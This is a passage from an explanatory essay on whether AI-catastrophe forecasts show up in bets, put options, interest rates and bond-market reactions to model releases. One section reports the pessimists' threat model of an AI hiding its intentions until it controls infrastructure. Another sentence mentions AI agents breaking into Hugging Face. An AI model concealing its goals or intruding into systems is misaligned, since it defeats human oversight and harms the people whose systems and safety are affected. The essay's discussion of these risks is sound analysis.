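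Over this shorter period, doubling the money means a real interest rate of about 21% a year. Someone who could otherwise earn 1% on savings should accept only if she thinks she has at least a 48% chance of never having to repay. If her alternative were to borrow at a real rate of 10%, a 29% chance would be enough. Colbourn said he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income, and was paying about 10% on loans against his cryptocurrency. He put his chance of never having to repay Grilo at about 50%, so the bet fits what he says he believes.

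He also had other reasons to accept. He thought 10,000 would do far more for PauseAI in 2024 than 19,000 would at the end of 2027, and he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. Above all, he wanted to show people how serious he was. Critics objected that bets made for publicity make it harder to work out what the bettor believes, and nobody can infer a precise probability from this one. But Colbourn offered to go as high as $250,000 and said he could sell a rental house to pay. Someone who only wanted attention could get it for less money, so Colbourn probably does expect something terrible, whether he puts the probability at 30% or 60%.

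Grilo puts the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, but he didn't need to be nearly that confident to take the bet. He calculated that it was worthwhile if he could expect to get back at least 60% of what Colbourn would owe him.

Neither man found a good way to guarantee the payment. Colbourn had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce a contract that used his house as security. An automatic contract in cryptocurrency would have tied up far more money than the bet itself, in case the cryptocurrency's price fell. Grilo therefore had to rely on Colbourn's reputation, which might matter less to Colbourn if he still thought in 2027 that the world was about to end.

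Colbourn later also bet with Caplan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colbourn $250, and that Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world lasts until 2030. That is a return of 19% to 26% a year after inflation, depending on when in 2026 they agreed. Caplan considers this a much better deal for himself than his bet with Yudkowsky, but argues that pessimists should prefer it too, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected in 2017.

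Until then, nobody had tried to make the same bet with him. Grilo, who offers to stake up to $10,000 against rapid progress in AI, has written to several prominent people who worry about it, without success. One replied that $10,000 might be too little to be worth the trouble. Their reluctance would be embarrassing if most of them claimed to be 60% sure of doom by 2030, but someone who puts the chance at 10% should refuse the bet.

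Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and thinks that anyone who took such views seriously would. Whether heavy borrowing makes sense also depends on the probability of extinction. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, which should make people roughly one percentage point a year more impatient to spend. That might justify a better holiday, but not heavy borrowing. Caplan's objection is harder for Colbourn to answer, because his estimate of 50% by the end of 2027 came to about 17% a year.

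### Cowen's challenge

Since 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen has pressed pessimists to bet against the stock market instead. This avoids many of the problems with Caplan's bets, because a pessimist doesn't need to find a willing sceptic or trust the sceptic to pay. The pessimist would buy *put options*, contracts that pay their holder if an asset's price falls below a set level before a set date. Cowen recommends puts that are far "out of the money", meaning the set level is well below today's price. These are cheap and pay out only in a crash.

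In *Mistakes in financial economics*, published in August 2026, Cowen suggests that pessimists spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keep the rest of their savings in ordinary investments. He argues that most bad scenarios pass through "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe", when a holder could cash in well before everyone dies. If the trouble never comes, the buyer can treat the cost as a premium for insurance she didn't need. He suspects that pessimists don't buy puts because, deep down, they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

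Cowen gives little credit to people who point to the AI shares they own. These long positions, which gain when prices rise, offer a normal return for their risk even if the owner is completely wrong about AI. He thinks people show their true beliefs through short positions, which gain when prices fall.

The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, had complained that this misses the point. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so he thinks betting against the market would be a terrible idea. He also sees a real chance that AI kills everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless. The American political commentator Matthew Yglesias makes a similar reply in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). He writes that the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia, which paid off well, and to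 get a job at Anthropic. Some also recommend options that pay only if the stock market rises rapidly.

Yglesias splits the worried side's view into two claims, that AI will advance in a transformative way and that this brings a significant chance of extinction. The first claim matters most to an investor, so in financial terms the opposite of the worried view is "it's all a bubble", and a worried person and an enthusiast agree on most investment decisions. He admits it is a little embarrassing that the worried side is so hard to tell apart from the optimists.

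Cowen is mostly right about what long positions reveal. We can't infer anything about people's views of AI from their owning an index fund. He is less convincing about options that pay only in a boom. These expire worthless if the boom doesn't come, so someone who buys them probably does believe that AI will transform the economy. But an enthusiast who thinks extinction is impossible would buy them too, so buying them can't show that someone believes in the danger.

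*Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reposts part of an essay from the blog Model Thinking that makes a formal argument for staying invested. In the essay's model, an investor can hold a safe bond, a risky AI share and a risky share in some other business. A chance of doom makes all future money less valuable to her, as impatience would, so she has a reason to spend more and save less. But it doesn't change the balance between risk and return among the three assets, so she should divide her remaining savings among them as before.

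That result depends on each share's average return and risk staying the same from year to year. Cowen claims they won't, because the danger will become visible and prices will fall before the catastrophe. According to the essay, some sets of beliefs might still justify a short position. Cowen and the pessimists therefore disagree about whether the catastrophe will come with a warning.

### Would there be a warning?

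Many pessimists have told Cowen that nobody will worry until it is too late. An AI capable of taking over might hide its intentions until it had won, and it could already control the infrastructure by the time anybody worried. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, Cowen replies that people who say this are predicting that their own ideas won't spread. He asks why anyone should hold the view today if the next twenty years of events and arguments won't persuade a single additional investor. In *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he makes the point again to someone who had written that no humans would worry until it was too late, noting that the writer "is already a human worried about a takeover or dying".

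This is a good reply to anyone who claims that no evidence could appear in advance. Many people noticed such evidence in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. But Cowen assumes that investors who accept the argument will sell, and they may have no reason to. A fund manager might come to believe that AI will either make companies far more profitable or kill everyone. She could only enjoy her returns in the first case, so she might keep her shares or even buy more. Her belief could spread to every investor on Wall Street without causing a crash.

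Stock prices could also keep rising while people lost control and their lives got worse, for instance if AI systems ran most companies and traded with one another. A put would then pay nothing in the scenario its owner feared. Even a put that did pay might do so after banks had failed, or when its owner had only weeks to spend the money.

Cowen rejects the complaint that such puts would be useless after a sudden catastrophe. He argues that someone who bought them out of savings and then died with everyone else would never have had to cut her spending. This is true if she would otherwise have left the money in the bank, but less true of someone like Colbourn, who would have given it to a campaign he hoped would prevent the disaster.

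Cowen also dismisses several objections from the podcast host Rob Wiblin. One is that people may not know which shares to bet against. Cowen replies that such people can't think the risk is very broad, since a disaster for the whole economy would hit the whole market. Another is that they would need a contract that lasts ten years. He replies that they can buy new puts as the old ones expire. This works, but at his suggested $5,000 to $10,000 a year, it would cost $50,000 to $100,000 over a decade if no crash came. Whether that is good value depends on how likely the buyer thinks a crash is.

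### How likely would a crash have to be?

Suppose a one-year put pays 20 times its price if the market crashes and nothing otherwise. A buyer who spends $5,000 gets $100,000 in a crash. She breaks even on average if the chance of a crash is 5% a year, since 0.05 × 20 = 1.

A dollar may be worth more to her during a crash, when she might have lost her job and her other savings. If it is worth *m* times as much as usual, the chance has to exceed 5% divided by *m*. That threshold is 2.5% if a dollar is worth twice as much as usual, and 10% if she expects the payout to be half as useful as money today because society is falling apart.

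A pessimist might give catastrophe a 2% chance each year and expect a crash to come first in half of those cases. That leaves a 1% chance each year of an AI crash she could collect on. She would expect each dollar spent on puts to return 20 cents, so she can decline Cowen's offer without contradicting herself.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance over ten years | Average payout per $1, if a crash comes first half the time | Value of that payout if money is worth twice as much in a crash |
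|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| 2% | 18% | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| 5% | 40% | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 10% | 65% | $1.00 | $2.00 |

On these numbers, declining to bet becomes hard to defend for someone who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at about 10%, or 5% if they would need the money twice as much in a crash. Hubinger's minimum matches the 1% row, and Hinton's 10 to 20% over thirty years works out to less than 1% a year. Colbourn's 17% a year is well above both thresholds. If he thinks a crash would precede the catastrophe half the time, each dollar spent on puts would return about $1.70 on average. He could still have a reason to refuse, because he thinks money does far more than twice as much good at PauseAI now as it would in 2028.

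The threshold depends on the price of the put. A put that pays only in a much deeper crash might return 100 times its price, so the buyer would break even at a 1% chance. The pessimist with the 2% credence would be indifferent if she expected a deep enough crash.

Cowen's case is stronger than the simple calculation suggests, because the table also leaves out crashes unrelated to an AI catastrophe, in which a put would pay too. If our pessimist thinks an ordinary crash has a 3% chance each year, her total chance of a crash rises to 4%, and each dollar spent on puts returns 80 cents on average. She should then buy if money would be worth just 25% more to her in a crash, which seems quite likely.

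But her beliefs about AI should also affect her estimate of the chance of an ordinary crash. In 2026, one of the most obvious things that could crash the market is AI companies disappointing their investors. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy will probably think this less likely than other investors do. If she puts the chance of an ordinary crash at 1% instead of 3%, her total falls to 2%, and each dollar returns 40 cents. Her decision to buy therefore depends as much on whether she thinks AI is a bubble as on whether she fears extinction.

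Declining to buy put options is therefore weak evidence of disbelief for most people who warn of AI catastrophe. It would be much stronger evidence if the person had said that a catastrophe was more likely than not within ten years, that markets would panic first, and that the money would still be useful. Few published forecasts address the last two points.

### The market fall of late 2026

Share prices did fall soon after Cowen's posts. By 19 November 2026 the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, had dropped more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). An analyst in that article attributed the pressure on AI companies to worries about a bubble, the companies' financing and whether the investment would pay off. Technology shares had also fallen after the American midterm elections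 because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. Shares linked to data centres fell sharply on 5 November for this reason, according to Fitzgerald's *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory* (2026).

The Nasdaq lost 5.28% on 20 November, according to ETV Bharat's *US Stock Market Crash* (2026), which blamed high valuations and heavy spending by AI companies. Nvidia's shares fell 14% while regulators were investigating its accounts, and Anthropic's fell 9.1% on their second day of trading. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that AI shares were recovering by 1 December. The Nasdaq closed the next day up 6.2% for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026).

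Most of these explanations concern profits, and someone who thought AI was overrated could have predicted the same fall. The fear of regulation is closer to what Cowen has in mind, because voters and politicians can become alarmed long before any takeover, and their reaction can hurt AI companies. But data centres had separately become an election issue, so even this part of the fall may have had little to do with fear of extinction.

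The Nasdaq's moves on 3 and 4 December offer a better comparison. Warnings about AI safety risks, involving the National Security Agency, shook the index on 3 December, according to a German market report, *US-Schluss* (2026), but published closing levels imply that it ended the day about 0.3% higher. On 4 December it fell 2.37% after disappointing jobs figures and a report about OpenAI's performance against its revenue targets, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Closing Report* (2026). Investors seem to have cared more about OpenAI's sales than about the safety warnings, though two days can't prove much, and market reporters often have to guess why prices moved.

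The November fall does not settle the dispute. It shows that AI companies can lose a great deal of value quickly, as Cowen's strategy requires, but the far out-of-the-money puts he recommends would probably have paid nothing. Puts set 40% below the market price, for example, would have paid only if the Nasdaq had fallen several times as far as it did. Chivers and Yglesias could add that anyone who had held the index all year was still ahead.

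### Betting on events that people will live to see

Another approach is to bet on something that should happen before a catastrophe, such as rapid progress in AI. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who expected slower progress than many in AI safety, offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur before 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, lists some of the milestones, including a score above 80% on every task in a well-known set of exam questions and a training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent. Traders on the site at one point gave the pair an 8% chance of winning.

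The stakes are higher in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 that it won't. At these odds, MacAskill's side can expect a profit only if it thinks the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll's side only if it thinks the chance is below 20%. Sums this large make it much less likely that either side is posing, but the bet is about growth, not catastrophe. Someone who expected a boom with no danger could join MacAskill, while someone who expected extinction before the boom should prefer Moll's side, although she might not be alive to collect the money.

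In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet meant to cover both good and bad outcomes. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. He wins $5,000 if Caplan judges that one of several dramatic changes has plausibly occurred by the end of 2044. The bet handles vague terms by having Karnofsky trust his opponent to interpret them, which works between friends for $5,000 but might not for $240,000.

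Even in a bet on capabilities, someone can be right and still lose. One critic of a proposed bet on the arrival of superintelligence imagined that an AI could automate everything by 2027, but that the forecasting site used to settle the bet didn't resolve the question until 2030. The person who expected rapid progress would then lose on a technicality. If she also thinks civilisation may not last until the question is resolved, she has even less reason to accept the bet.

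Simon Lermen has proposed betting on policy. A pessimist might bet that the United States will halt the building of data centres, because she would expect to live longer after a halt and so have more use for the winnings. Suppose she thinks a halt is 10% likely, and that her chance of surviving to spend her money is 90% with a halt and 50% without one. A dollar in cash is worth 54 cents to her on average (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5), while a contract that pays a dollar only if the halt happens is worth 9 cents (0.1 × 0.9). She should be willing to pay up to 9/54 of a dollar, or about 17 cents, for the contract, even though she thinks a halt is only 10% likely.

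That is a clever way to make belief in doom affect a price while everyone is still alive. But an onlooker who sees her pay 17 cents can't tell whether she fears extinction or just thinks the halt has a 17% chance. If many people bet like her, the price would also predict the government's actions less accurately.

Another objection is that excellent policies might make everyone so safe and rich that she would have little use for the winnings. The bet would also give her opponents a financial reason to block the policy, and tie up money she could have spent campaigning for it. One commenter doubted that any of this would matter, because critics who accuse pessimists of insincerity wouldn't change their minds even if the pessimists bought a perfect contract.

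Remmelt Ellen, who wants to restrict AI companies, bet $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, that the AI industry would crash by the end of 2026. The odds implied a probability of about 17%. Ellen thought the probability was roughly 25%, and Abramovitch thought it was about 4%. To win, Ellen needed at least two of three conditions to be met, based on the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business. He planned to spend any winnings on organising resistance to the weakened companies, so he would have received the money when it was most useful to him.

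Early in 2026 Ellen lowered his estimate to one in eight. By then, according to one commenter, OpenAI and Anthropic had earned too much for his conditions to be met. Abramovitch asked him to pay. The fall in share prices that November did not affect the bet, because it was on revenue.

Ellen expected AI companies to run short of money, and both he and Abramovitch thought progress would be more gradual than in the most dramatic forecasts. Marcus (2026) has a similar view, and wrote in *Two ways it might all fall apart* that he still expected the AI market to collapse "sooner or later". Since Marcus doesn't think AI is about to kill everyone, he would have a better reason than Hubinger to buy Cowen's puts.

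## What do bond yields and share prices say about AI risk?

Few pessimists seem to have bought Cowen's put options, but people's expectations about the future also affect how much they save. People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or to be far richer in a few years. If enough investors came to expect either outcome from AI, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract their money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 post. Long-term real interest rates were low, so they concluded that investors didn't expect AI to transform the world or end it within the next thirty to fifty years.

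We might be able to learn from interest rates whether the people who manage the world's savings agree with Hubinger's forecast, though not whether he believes it himself. Their view matters to anyone deciding how much weight to give the forecast.

### Why a saver would ask for more interest

Suppose a woman is considering lending $100 for a year, prices are stable, and she values a dollar next year as much as a dollar today. She will lend at zero interest. If she learns there is a 2.2% chance that everyone will die within the year, she should ask for about $102.25 back, because a 97.8% chance of $102.25 is worth $100 to her on average.

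Growth has a similar effect for a different reason. If she expects to be 30% richer next year, an extra dollar will matter less to her then than it does now. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how rich someone is, in which case she should ask for $130.

The general condition, which economists call the Euler equation, is

1 = *β*(1 − *h*)(1 + *r*) × E[*u*′(*C*₁) / *u*′(*C*₀)]

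Here *β* is her patience, *h* is the chance of extinction within the year, and *r* is the real interest rate. The last term is how much she expects an extra dollar of spending to be worth next year, compared with one today. If future growth roughly follows a bell curve, the equation simplifies to

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *h* − ½*γ*²*V*

where *ρ* is impatience, *g* is expected growth in spending, *V* is the variance of that growth, and *γ* is risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, derive the same rule but count the risk of extinction as part of impatience.

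The final term lowers the rate because people who are unsure about their future income save more as a precaution. If *γ* is 2 and yearly growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the term lowers the rate by only 0.08 points. If the standard deviation is ten points, it lowers the rate by 2 points.

A 20% chance of extinction within ten years is a yearly chance of about 2.2%, since a 97.8% chance of surviving each year compounds to about 80% over ten years. If investors generally believed this, the ten-year real rate should be about 2.2 percentage points higher than otherwise. The same calculation roughly estimates how other forecasts would affect real rates if investors shared them.

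| Forecast | Points added to the real rate over that period |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | Less than 0.01 |
| Hinton: 10–20% within thirty years | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Hubinger: more than 10% within ten years | At least 1 |
| For comparison: 20% within ten years | 2.2 |
| Colbourn: about 50% by the end of 2027 | 17 or more |

Explosive growth would have a much larger effect if investors were certain of it. Chow and colleagues calculate that if impatience is 1% and risk aversion is 1, raising certain growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. But no investor is certain of such growth. If there is a 20% chance of 30% growth throughout the decade and an 80% chance of 2%, the ten-year rate rises by only about 2 points. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be almost fourteen times as rich, so an extra dollar would be worth almost as little to them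 as if they were dead. We therefore couldn't tell from a high real rate whether investors expected a catastrophe or a boom.

The prospect of a disaster that most people would survive should have the opposite effect and lower interest rates, because people who expect AI to leave them poor but alive should save more. Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" could therefore push rates up or down, depending on whether he means a disaster that most people would survive.

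### How low were rates, and what did that show?

At the end of 2022, ten-year and thirty-year American inflation-linked bonds both paid a real rate of 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond with a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for these rates. Either investors were right and transformative AI was probably decades away, or they were badly wrong and at least $1 trillion could be made in the market for American government bonds alone.

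To check the theory, they compared real interest rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following ten to twenty years. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth. By this pattern, the American ten-year rate of 1.6% implied growth of about 2.6% a year, though they warned against taking that number seriously.

The pattern isn't strong evidence, because the decades overlap and both rates and growth changed slowly. The graph would look similar if both had drifted downwards for unrelated reasons. Good investment opportunities could also raise both growth and, by increasing demand for loans, interest rates, even if savers didn't expect the growth.

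Chow and colleagues partly met these objections in their later paper. They used professional forecasts of inflation and growth from 89 countries over three decades, and adjusted interest rates for each government's estimated risk of default. They found that real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and tended to rise when those expectations rose. They also used bursts of valuable new patents as a source of changes in expected growth, which makes it less likely that something else was driving both rates and expectations. In the June 2026 version, they again find that medium-term real rates move with both expected and actual growth. Earlier studies, which often used shorter-term rates or cruder measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship.

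Evidence on extinction is much scarcer because nobody can measure how the risk has changed over time. The researchers relied mostly on studies of people who learned something about their own lifespan. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that, during the Cold War, Americans who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. These findings support the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that bond investors take human extinction into account.

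Low real rates are strong evidence that investors in general don't share Colbourn's forecast, which would have added at least 17 points to those rates. They are weak evidence about whether investors share Hubinger's forecast, which at its minimum would have added one point, too little for anyone to pick out from other changes. In March 2022 the American ten-year real rate was below −1%, and by the end of the year it had risen by more than 2.6 points, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years would add less than that.

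### Why have rates risen since?

Real rates have risen this decade. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that many estimates of the natural rate are about 1 percentage point higher than in 2020. The natural rate is the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. By September 2026, yields on long-term US government bonds were reaching their highest levels in years, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). Those yields include expected inflation as well as the real rate. Matthew Klein, who writes an economics newsletter, points out that real yields were higher still before the productivity boom of the 1990s.

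A one-point rise is about what we would expect if all investors had come to accept Hubinger's minimum since 2020. But many other things have pushed yields up. A Reuters columnist cites an oil shock linked to Iran and hopes of higher productivity. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors now pay less extra for the safety of Treasuries, so the government has to offer higher interest.

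The AI industry can also raise yields by borrowing. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), describes how loans for data centres add to the supply of long-term bonds that investors have to absorb. In Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), one fund manager compared the spending, then $750 to $850 billion a year, to a government stimulus programme. MSCI thinks this effect has limits, because investors have started to treat the technology companies' bonds as riskier and therefore less like Treasuries. Investors can demand higher yields because there are more bonds to buy, even if they have no opinion on superintelligence.

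Christensen and Rudebusch tried to separate some of these causes by adding up changes in the natural rate during three-day windows around particular kinds of news. News about government budgets explained about 20% of the rise. Around releases of new AI models, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on the estimate. Meetings of the Federal Reserve didn't explain the rise either, and the two economists call it a puzzle. The rise is therefore hard to attribute to growing fear of AI, although fear that spread gradually between model releases wouldn't show up in the three-day windows.

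### Could investors be worried while rates stay low?

Critics of Chow and colleagues doubt that a belief in approaching catastrophe would affect interest rates at all. Traders correct a share price that is too low because they expect to profit when it rises, but they can't expect a similar reward for correcting interest rates if they are sure that everyone will be dead in ten years.

Suppose a contract pays $100 on the day after AI either kills everyone or makes everyone extremely rich. The money would be useless to whoever owned the contract, so nobody should want to buy it on the last day before AI does either. Someone who bought it a day earlier couldn't resell it, so she shouldn't want it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the present.

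The trader's only useful response is to spend more of her own money, which won't noticeably move interest rates because the world's assets are worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. For rates to rise much, tens of millions of people would have to save less. On this view, the real interest rate reflects what well-off savers in general expect more than what the best-informed traders expect.

One reply is that she can profit if other people become worried before the catastrophe. If the yield on a thirty-year inflation-linked bond that pays everything at the end rises from 1.6% to 2.6%, its price falls by about a quarter. Someone who had borrowed such bonds and sold them could then buy them back for less and keep the difference. But this is a bet on when other savers will change their minds, much like the bet Cowen recommends. Chow and colleagues also suggest borrowing cheaply for a long period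 and giving the money away now, for example to AI safety research. This doesn't depend on other people becoming worried, but few people can borrow enough to affect the market.

The critics' objection applies most strongly to someone certain of doom and much less to Hubinger. If he puts the risk at a little over 10%, money will still matter to him in almost nine cases out of ten, so he has an ordinary reason to bet against a price he thinks is wrong. But the price is off by only about one percentage point, and he would have to be confident that nothing else would push rates down.

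Another objection is that people plan for the future in which they survive, just as a losing card player assumes that the next card will save her. The comparison doesn't quite work, because the player loses nothing by assuming this, while a saver gives up spending she could have enjoyed whether or not the world ended. The chance that it will end should therefore affect her choice.

A harder objection to answer is that many bondholders have never thought about the question. A pension fund may buy thirty-year bonds because it has promised to pay pensions in thirty years, and its managers may have no view on extinction. A low real rate would then mean that many investors had no opinion, not that they had confidently rejected Hubinger's. This explanation was more convincing in 2023 than after Coxon's post spread widely. Yet in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an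 Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth still weren't showing up in interest rates.

Two objections apply to growth but not to extinction, which would leave rich and poor alike with no use for their savings. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new products as well as more of the existing ones, people may want extra money even when they are rich, and expected growth needn't raise rates much. The second objection is that most people might expect AI to enrich only a small elite. Chow and colleagues reply that the wealthy have the most influence on interest rates, so their expectations would matter most.

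### What happens to yields when a new model appears?

Interest rates depend on too many things for their level to settle the argument. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked instead at how yields changed when investors received news about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major new models.

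Treasury yields usually started to fall ten to fifteen trading days before each release, possibly because some outsiders had already tried the models. At some maturities the average fall was more than ten *basis points*, or a tenth of a percentage point, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The argument of Chow and colleagues implies that yields should have risen instead if investors took each release as a sign that either extinction or explosive growth was closer.

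A lot of other news arrived in these periods, so the economists tested whether falls this large could easily have happened by chance. In a *permutation test*, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years 5,000 times and counted how often this gave a change as extreme as the real one. In a *time-shift test*, they kept the real dates but moved the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This second test allowed for the possibility that companies time their releases in response to each other, but it left out releases after early July 2025.

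They also used the forecasting site Metaculus to divide the releases into two groups. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table shows the probability of a change at least as extreme as the one observed if the releases had no connection with yields, corrected for testing many different bonds.

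| Releases | Window, in trading days before and after | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| 17 where forecasts moved earlier | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 17 where forecasts moved earlier | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 where forecasts moved later | 15 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 13 where forecasts moved later | 30 | 74.4% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly good for the shorter window and for releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. It is much weaker for the longer window, so it is less certain that the effect lasts six weeks than that yields fall. In another test, the economists ranked the releases by how far forecasts moved and by how far yields moved, and the two rankings were clearly related over the shorter window but not over the longer one.

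The result doesn't depend on any single release. This matters because GPT-4 and the first Claude appeared on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The fall also remained when Andrews and Farboodi allowed for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. But it was no longer statistically significant when they removed certain pairs or trios of releases.

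Yields fell after good news about AI progress but didn't rise after bad news, perhaps because the bad news wasn't so bad. Metaculus users were also forecasting whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, and their average probability rose slightly even around the 13 releases that pushed back the forecast date for general AI. By autumn 2023, it was consistently above 95%.

### Did investors become less afraid?

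In a simple economic model, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth or think money is less likely to become worthless. Money would become worthless if everyone died, or if AI made everything so abundant that nobody needed to buy anything. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of one of these outcomes by 0.098 points, or some of both. Across all 30 releases, this adds up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected growth or 2.93 points in the yearly chance of one of these outcomes.

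The probability figure is very hard to believe on its own. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have needed to start with at least a 2.93% yearly chance of an extreme outcome, or about 26% over ten years. The ten-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so without that risk it would have had to be about −1.3%.

Andrews and Farboodi also have more direct evidence against this explanation. Suppose two bonds each make a single payment on the same day ten years from now, and one costs $60 and the other $75. If investors come to think there is a 20% chance that money will be worthless by then, and their other beliefs stay the same, both prices should fall by a fifth, to $48 and $60. The first bond would still cost 80% as much as the second.

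The ratio between the two prices therefore changes only when investors change their beliefs about futures in which money still has value. Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary Treasuries with inflation-linked ones that mature on the same date. Around model releases, the ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to the inflation-linked ones, at least for bonds lasting nine years or more.

So a change in the chance of extinction or limitless abundance can't fully explain the fall in yields. At least part of the fall came from changed beliefs about ordinary futures, probably including lower expected inflation. The test can't show whether fear of extinction also changed, because any such change would have cancelled out.

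### Other reasons yields might fall

Several economists have explained how investors could become more optimistic about AI while bond yields fell. In Caleb Maresca's model, for example, AI concentrates wealth among people who own risky assets such as shares, while wage earners who hold safe bonds expect to lose out. The wage earners save more, which lowers the safe interest rate. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to nearly zero in his main calculations even though economic growth rises from 2% to 11%.

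A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached the opposite conclusion. In that model, the households that are richest when AI arrives gain control of the most AI labour, and competition to build up wealth beforehand pushes interest rates up. Both models are about growth and who benefits from it. The effect of AI on interest rates can evidently change direction with a few assumptions, which makes it hard to infer investors' beliefs from bond yields.

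A related explanation is a glut of savings. Rich people tend to save a larger share of their income, so if AI mostly makes the rich richer, they will have more money to lend and interest rates will fall. In this case, everyone can expect to become better off, though some far more than others.

Good news about AI may also make the American government a safer borrower, as Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When the economy grows faster, the government collects much more tax, but most of its spending hardly changes. According to official estimates, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, which includes pensions and health care.

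They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points, although elsewhere in the article they put the fall at about one point. Using the smaller figure, investors would only need to raise their growth forecast by about 0.014 points a year to explain a fall of ten basis points, but this assumes that Congress won't use the extra revenue to cut taxes. Andrews and Farboodi also point out that the price of insurance against an American default barely moved around most of the release dates, whereas it should have fallen if investors thought the government had become safer.

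Even the Federal Reserve's policymakers disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, one of its governors, expects higher rates because he thinks companies will borrow more to invest in AI and households will save less. Kevin Warsh, its chair, thinks AI will lower costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates for some time, as Christensen and Rudebusch describe.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that Treasury yields moved in opposite directions after releases of closed and open AI models, which none of these explanations had predicted. Of the 47 releases he examined between late 2022 and 2025, 24 were of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and 23 were of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. By fifteen trading days after a release, thirty-year Treasury yields had fallen 13 to 18 basis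 points for closed models and risen 11 to 15 for open ones. When he combined all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

Fear could explain why yields rose after open releases. Yudkowsky has called releasing powerful models openly "sheer catastrophe", and if bond investors agreed with him, an open release would make them less willing to save and yields would rise. But open models also let many more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies may need to borrow, which would also raise yields. Björkegren found that expected inflation rose after open releases and fell after closed ones, which a greater chance of extinction wouldn't explain. The evidence for the rise after open releases is also weaker than for the fall after closed ones.

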